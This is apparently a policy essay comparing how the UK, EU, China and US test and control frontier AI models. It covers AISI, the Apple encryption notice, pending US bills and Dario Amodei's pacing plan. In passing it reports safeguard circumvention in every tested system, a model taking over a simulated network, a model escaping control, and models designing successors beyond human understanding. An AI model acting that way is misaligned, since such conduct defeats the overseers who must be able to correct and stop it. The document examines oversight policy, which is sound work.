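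In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. China's approach is almost the opposite, since it puts speech first on the list of risks.

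The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. A government that wants a developer's investment has a reason to criticise that developer less. AISI has still published unflattering findings, including that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network.

AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *The UK has already built the watchdog*. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

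The system cards that credit AISI with finding flaws are one sign of its effect on developers, but companies choose what to put in them, so the cards may omit flaws that a developer refused to fix. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, stated that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. One type of attack that had taken them minutes took several hours on a later generation of models. This suggests that safeguards had improved, but it does not show how much of the improvement was due to AISI.

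AISI is a civilian body, but it has close links to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, through the National Cyber Security Centre and its own staff. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director, according to Transformer. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI.

Such links help testers understand real attackers and get government attention for their findings. They also create a conflict of interest, because GCHQ breaks into foreign networks as well as defending British ones, and a flaw that AISI finds might be useful to it. GCHQ has published the process it uses to decide whether to disclose flaws, but outsiders cannot check individual decisions. There is no public evidence that AISI has withheld a flaw from a developer so that spies could exploit it.

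The main weakness of voluntary testing is that testers can lose access. AISI wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, after reports that Washington wanted to test new models first. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

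The governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models. In December 2025, LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that no bill had appeared. In October 2026 the government was still examining stronger legal protections, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A law could guarantee AISI access to models sold in Britain, but it might also make developers more guarded with testers whose findings could lead to a fine.

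### The secret notice to Apple

The British government is much less restrained when it wants access to data. In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that the Home Office, the interior ministry, had secretly ordered Apple to give the authorities access to encrypted iCloud backups. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that stores the encryption keys only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the data. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain later that month instead of weakening it.

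Under the United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a "technical capability notice", which requires a company to build or keep the means to help investigators. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a senior judge must approve it. The company may not reveal the notice. It can ask the minister to review it and can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court that often sits in private.

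The government had a serious purpose, since encryption can hide evidence of terrorism and child abuse. A notice does not let police read anyone's data without a separate warrant. But no public test established how many investigations the feature had obstructed, and every British customer who wanted the feature was left with weaker protection. A back door could also have helped criminals and foreign spies, as the Juniper case showed. The Home Office would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed, so the public could not weigh these harms against the benefits.

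In April 2025 the tribunal refused to keep the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop a demand that would have given it access to Americans' encrypted data. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new notice limited to British users. American pressure therefore seems to have given Americans more protection than the British procedure gave anyone.

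The same powers might apply to AI developers, because the Act defines telecommunications services broadly enough that it could cover a chatbot that stores its users' conversations. No such notice is publicly known, but under the secrecy rules one could exist without the public knowing. A developer may trust AISI with its model and still worry about what another part of the government could order.

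### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He cited a letter in which AISI said, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. AISI also warned in the letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

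Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in that city on 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
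- AI serves the public good, including science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three aims fall within security oversight, and none requires a government to choose a developer's customers. The last aim is so broad that a government could use it to justify almost any restriction. The proposal does not specify who would appoint the experts or whether they could stop a release. AISI is to publish draft technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may answer some of those questions.

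Trump is an obstacle to any such agreement. According to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. China may find it easier to agree in principle, since its Commerce Ministry also gave keeping AI "under human control" as a reason for its proposed export restrictions. Britain and China could therefore sign the same wording, but Britain could use it to support independent testing and China to license exports. The compact would need to specify what governments may do in the name of human control.

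### The arrangements compared

The table applies the five opening questions to each arrangement. The Apple notice has its own column because it has a different legal basis from AISI's work and gives the company far less choice.

| Question | China: assessment and filing | EU: AI Act | UK: AISI testing | UK: Apple notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the hazard, and did anyone measure it? | 31 risks, with political content first; the company measures them and officials check | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation and threats to rights; no compulsory evaluation announced yet | Mainly weapons, hacking and crime; AISI measures them and publishes some results | Evidence that investigators cannot read; no public measurement |
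| What law authorises the act? | Interim measures of 2023 | AI Act of 2024 | None; developers agree to take part | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 |
| What follows, and who decides? | The regulator can keep the service from the public | The Commission can demand changes, fine the company or restrict the model | The developer decides | The home secretary, with a judge's approval, can require the company to provide access |
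| Can the company refuse without an unrelated penalty? | Not if it wants to serve the Chinese public, and the conditions include political ones | It cannot lawfully refuse, but the penalties are in the Act | Yes, and no penalty is publicly known | It cannot lawfully refuse; Apple withdrew the feature |
| Can it see the reasons and contest them? | Published pass marks, but sometimes unclear reasons and little practical chance of appeal | Written reasons, access to most of the file before a fine, and review by EU judges | It sees the findings and can dispute them with the testers | It can seek a review or go to a tribunal, but may not disclose the notice |

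## Rules that would separate testing from other government aims

Britain separates testing from enforcement by giving its testers no power over releases, while the European Commission does both. The United States has no statute on who should test a frontier model or who may stop one. Several bills would change that, and American practice in transport, medicine and accounting provides examples of how such rules work.

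### An investigator, a regulator and private auditors

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone or ground a plane. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. After a plane crash, investigators ask for technical staff from the airline, the manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. They do not let those organizations' lawyers or insurers take part. The board usually publishes a preliminary report after about 30 days and votes on the probable cause in public, often more than a year later. It then makes recommendations, which the FAA may reject. Nobody can use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to hide things.

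When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the FAA grounded similar planes the next day. The NTSB, a separate agency that investigates accidents, took until June 2025 to determine the cause. It blamed Boeing's poor training and oversight of factory workers, and also criticised the FAA's supervision of Boeing. If the same agency had grounded the planes and investigated the accident, it would have had to criticise its own supervision.

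The comparison with AI fails on timing, because the NTSB investigates accidents that have already happened, whereas a test before release is a forecast of what strangers might do with a model. The NTSB's approach is better suited to AI incidents, such as the hacking tests that reached real companies in 2026. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The board would have no power to regulate, but it would be part of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, whereas the NTSB has been independent of the transport department since 1975.

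The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block both the testing of a new drug on people and its sale. A company must notify the FDA before it tries a new drug on people, and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. The company runs and pays for the trials, then submits the results with a fee of more than $4 million. For a drug with a new active ingredient, officials take up to 60 days to check that the application is complete and then aim to decide within ten months, or six for a priority drug. If the FDA refuses, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies. The company can send more evidence or ask for a hearing, and can challenge a final refusal in a federal appeals court.

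A drug has a stated use and dose, so a trial can measure its benefits and harms in advance. A general AI model has many uses, its developer keeps changing it, and much of the danger comes from people who misuse it. Leading developers also release new models every few months, so a model would be replaced before a ten-month review ended. The 30-day notice that drug companies give before human trials is a better precedent for AI, because the company can go ahead if the agency does nothing.

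Private auditors check the accounts of listed companies. After the fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to register and inspect these auditors. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but independent directors now do the hiring, the lead partner must change after five years, and the auditor cannot sell the client most kinds of consulting. The board can fine or bar a firm, which can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Registration does not guarantee good work. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in about 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed, though the general failure rate is probably lower because inspectors pick many of the riskier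 audits.

Accountants also have detailed, agreed rules to apply, and AI auditors do not. Khan found that OpenAI's June blueprint described its limits on state law in far more detail than the measurement methods and auditing bodies that the rest of the blueprint depended on. Congress can license auditors quickly, but it cannot create a reliable test of how dangerous a model is by passing a law.

### The bills and their status

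The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give CAISI a legal basis for the first time. It would remain inside NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and continue testing models under voluntary agreements. Its director would join any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Both rights would have mattered in June's dispute over Anthropic's models. The director would also have to publish a definition of the systems the bill covers, whereas the NSA's threshold is classified.

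The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice CAISI's current allocation, and the whole scheme would end after five years. Transformer reported that lawmakers wanted more money, but that a procedural rule limited them to a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The commerce secretary could study moving the centre out of NIST. Some members have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, which lack Commerce's mission of promoting growth.

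The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, was more ambitious. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. CAISI would have become a separate office of the Commerce Department and would have licensed private auditors, which developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire. Transformer noted that developers could have ignored their auditors' recommendations. The draft also ordered the commerce secretary to study how officials press AI companies to limit expression, although the Commerce Department is one of the departments that press them.

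The draft was split into smaller bills, and its safety provisions became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license auditors instead of CAISI. The act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use, a power that is not in the draft's summary.

The table gives the latest known status of each bill, based on AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

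| Bill | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Legal basis for CAISI, without enforcement powers | The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June; it had not reached the floor by 17 September |
| Great American AI Act | Larger CAISI, licensed auditors, three-year limit on state laws | Published as a draft on 4 June, then split into separate bills |
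| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Licensed auditors and emergency orders | Introduced on 23 July; Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory NSA review before release | Introduced on 10 November and sent to two House committees |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Legal basis for CAISI, from the Senate | Introduced on 26 February |

In September Obernolte said the House could combine the pieces of the draft for a vote in December. Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

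### Six choices for Congress

Congress first has to choose who does the testing. Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat behind the American AI Security Act, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His argument is persuasive for weapons tests that use secret information. For checking whether a company follows its own safety rules, private firms could hire faster than the government, which under the AI Security and Innovation Act could appoint only 15 experts outside normal pay rules. But each additional tester could leak a developer's secrets, and an auditor that depends on a few large clients has a motive to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act also makes licensed auditors immune from lawsuits over a disaster unless they commit wilful misconduct, so keeping them honest would depend mostly on licensing.

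A separate question is who should act on test results. Testers know best what a score means, but the power to block products would expose them to the lobbying that their independence is meant to prevent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would decide after consulting the under secretary, but would not need the under secretary's agreement. The secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order. If the department has published methods for measuring the danger, staff would also have to apply them and attach the result. This would take a few days and reveal when a secretary overrules the staff. However, the bill does not require the department to publish any methods, so a secretary could avoid this disclosure by never publishing them.

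Punishment is easier to separate from testing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general would sue for fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the reporting rules and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. The AI Security and Innovation Act goes further and bars every level of government from using information a developer gives the centre to regulate related activity. Like the protection of the NTSB's conclusions, this should encourage candour. It could also stop officials from acting on a dangerous discovery, because it is unclear whether the centre's own test results would count as information from the developer. An exception for imminent danger would fix this, but would make developers somewhat less candid.

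Publication rules have to balance public trust against the risk of helping attackers. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the director publish assessments but would not require it, so officials could silence the centre as they silenced CAISI. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers publish a redacted copy of each auditor's report within 30 days, and the under secretary could review excessive redactions. A similar rule could require government testers to publish the date and main conclusion of each test but withhold the method until the developer has fixed the flaw. A developer would lose some secrecy, and a competitor might learn roughly how capable its model was.

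What happens when time runs out matters more than the length of a review. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA 30 days, the same as in the June executive order, and possibly 30 more. If the agency had not finished by then, the developer could release the model. Such a deadline keeps an understaffed office from delaying a product indefinitely. But it also gives officials a reason to object to anything they have not had time to understand, and a developer a reason to answer their questions slowly.

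Appeals are the weakest part of the FRONTIER Act. A developer could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. But the secretary would choose the hearing officer. Judges could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Lutnick's order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a provisional order that long would have ended before a judge could review it. A better rule would let a federal judge with access to the secret evidence hear the company within a few days. Most judges know little about hacking, so they would need a technical adviser, and a judge might wrongly suspend a justified order.

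### A hacking ability found ten days before launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 20 March. On 10 March a test shows that the model can shut down hospital networks without human direction.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer's licensed auditor would run the test. If the auditor judged that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary by 13 March. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too urgent.

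Suppose the developer's new filter fails and the secretary issues a provisional order on 17 March. The order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted. If the developer asked for a hearing that day, it would get a decision by 16 April. The provisional order would lapse a week after the decision unless the secretary issued a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on new findings. A developer that fixed the filter on 25 March could apply for release and would get an answer by 8 April.

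The American AI Security Act would make the developer hand over the model much earlier. To launch on 20 March, it would have to give the NSA access by 18 February. The agency would then discover the danger on day 20, and the developer could still launch on time if it carried out the agency's recommendations within ten days. Otherwise the NSA could extend its review to 19 April. After that date, the developer could launch if the agency had not finished. According to MeriTalk's account of the bill, reviewers would see the developer's training information and safety tests as well as the model, so they might find the cause of the danger as well as the danger itself.

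The designs differ most when the government does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would go on sale on 20 March unless the secretary acted within a week of hearing from the auditor. A distracted secretary, or one who wanted the developer to succeed, could let the launch happen. Under the American AI Security Act, the launch would wait until the NSA had finished or missed its deadline, which protects the hospitals better.

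They also differ if the discovery is less serious. If the model could break only into home routers, an emergency order would probably be unlawful. The auditor could recommend a fix, but the developer would have 14 days to reply, and the model would be on sale by then. The NSA could still ask for changes and hold up the launch. This broader power would stop more ordinary dangers, but it would also give officials more chances to make unrelated requests. Congress could limit such requests by making the NSA tie each recommendation to a danger its tests had measured.

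### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei has asked for more than either design. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he called for a government power to block or reverse unsafe releases. Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, but only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending would have to comply (Quartz, 2026).

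The plan that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November has five parts and reaches further back, into training and the companies' own use of their models:

- Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed private testers would test models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
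- A much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it helped build its successor.
- The government could stop training or use if a model's abilities passed set limits without matching progress in safety.

The waiting period addresses a danger that a review before release would miss. A developer could use an unreleased model to design a better one, which could then design another, until nobody at the company understood the latest version. Amodei wants people to stay involved in that process. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun a shorter wait of 14 days, which exempts safety research, and has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, says Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could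 exceed. The FRONTIER Act would instead stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers.

The evaluators would resemble the government examiners who work full time inside large American banks. They could see problems weeks before an outside tester, and they would be harder to fool with a specially prepared version of a model. But they would see trade secrets, and after years in the same office they may start to think like the staff they supervise. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the commitment but wrote that companies were already giving evaluators less access than promised, to protect their intellectual property.

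Amodei's plan is an outline, not a bill, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### Objections and replies

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Large developers can afford lawyers and auditors that small competitors cannot, and a chief executive who drafts the rules can choose tests that suit the company's products. Sacks had already argued in September that Amodei had no business running Anthropic if he truly believed that frontier AI could end humanity. That charge about Amodei's consistency would not make the rules bad even if it were fair.

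The proposals' size limits address much of the complaint about costs. Under the FRONTIER Act, only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor for continuous assessment. The waiting period would not obviously help the leading company either, because if it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, competitors could catch up while the leader waited. Sacks has a stronger argument about who writes the tests. Published methods, and auditors whose income does not depend on the companies that helped write the rules, would reduce that risk. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, check the auditors' independence every year. But according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, each developer would choose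 its own auditor.

Others think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that people cannot control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). thezvi worries that a company acting in bad faith could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, finds a gap in the FRONTIER Act, which would require a developer to report a model that escaped its control even if nobody was harmed, but would let officials stop it only if they expected a disaster.

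The gap is deliberate, since a government that could stop a model over any incident would have leverage over every developer. But an emergency order comes too late for a model whose weights are already public. A compulsory test before release would therefore be more useful for open-weight models. It would not, however, bind a Chinese developer that publishes its weights abroad.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. The FRONTIER Act does more to restrain officials, because orders expire and the secretary has to prove the case, but it still concentrates power in the Commerce Department. The secretary would issue the orders, pick the hearing officer and appoint the under secretary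 who licenses the auditors. Congress could move the hearings to another body and give the under secretary a fixed term with Senate confirmation. Both changes would slow appointments, and a separate hearing body would have to build its own technical staff.

The hardest objection to answer is that a president may ignore the separation. The FRONTIER Act would guard against this by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Restrictions imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The clause would make a repeat of Lutnick's order much riskier for the government. But officials could give a different reason, such as foreign espionage or an unreliable supplier, and a judge would have to determine the real one. Quiet requests to delay a launch would also be hard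 to police, since few developers would sue over them.

Independent agencies are also less protected in practice than their statutes provide. In May 2025 Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and that year the Supreme Court let him dismiss members of other independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. A multi-member AI board might therefore be no safer from the White House than an office in the Commerce Department.

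The best argument for separation is that it makes interference easier to see and harder to justify. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to send Congress every emergency order within three days, with the reasons and any technical assessment. Congress will be more interested in this evidence from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

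Trump could still veto a law that restrained him. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate, but overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. To reach those totals, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin suggests starting with measures that both parties already support and using bills that Congress has to pass anyway. A rule that testers must publish their main conclusions by a fixed date would suit that approach, because members of both parties have objected to CAISI's silence.
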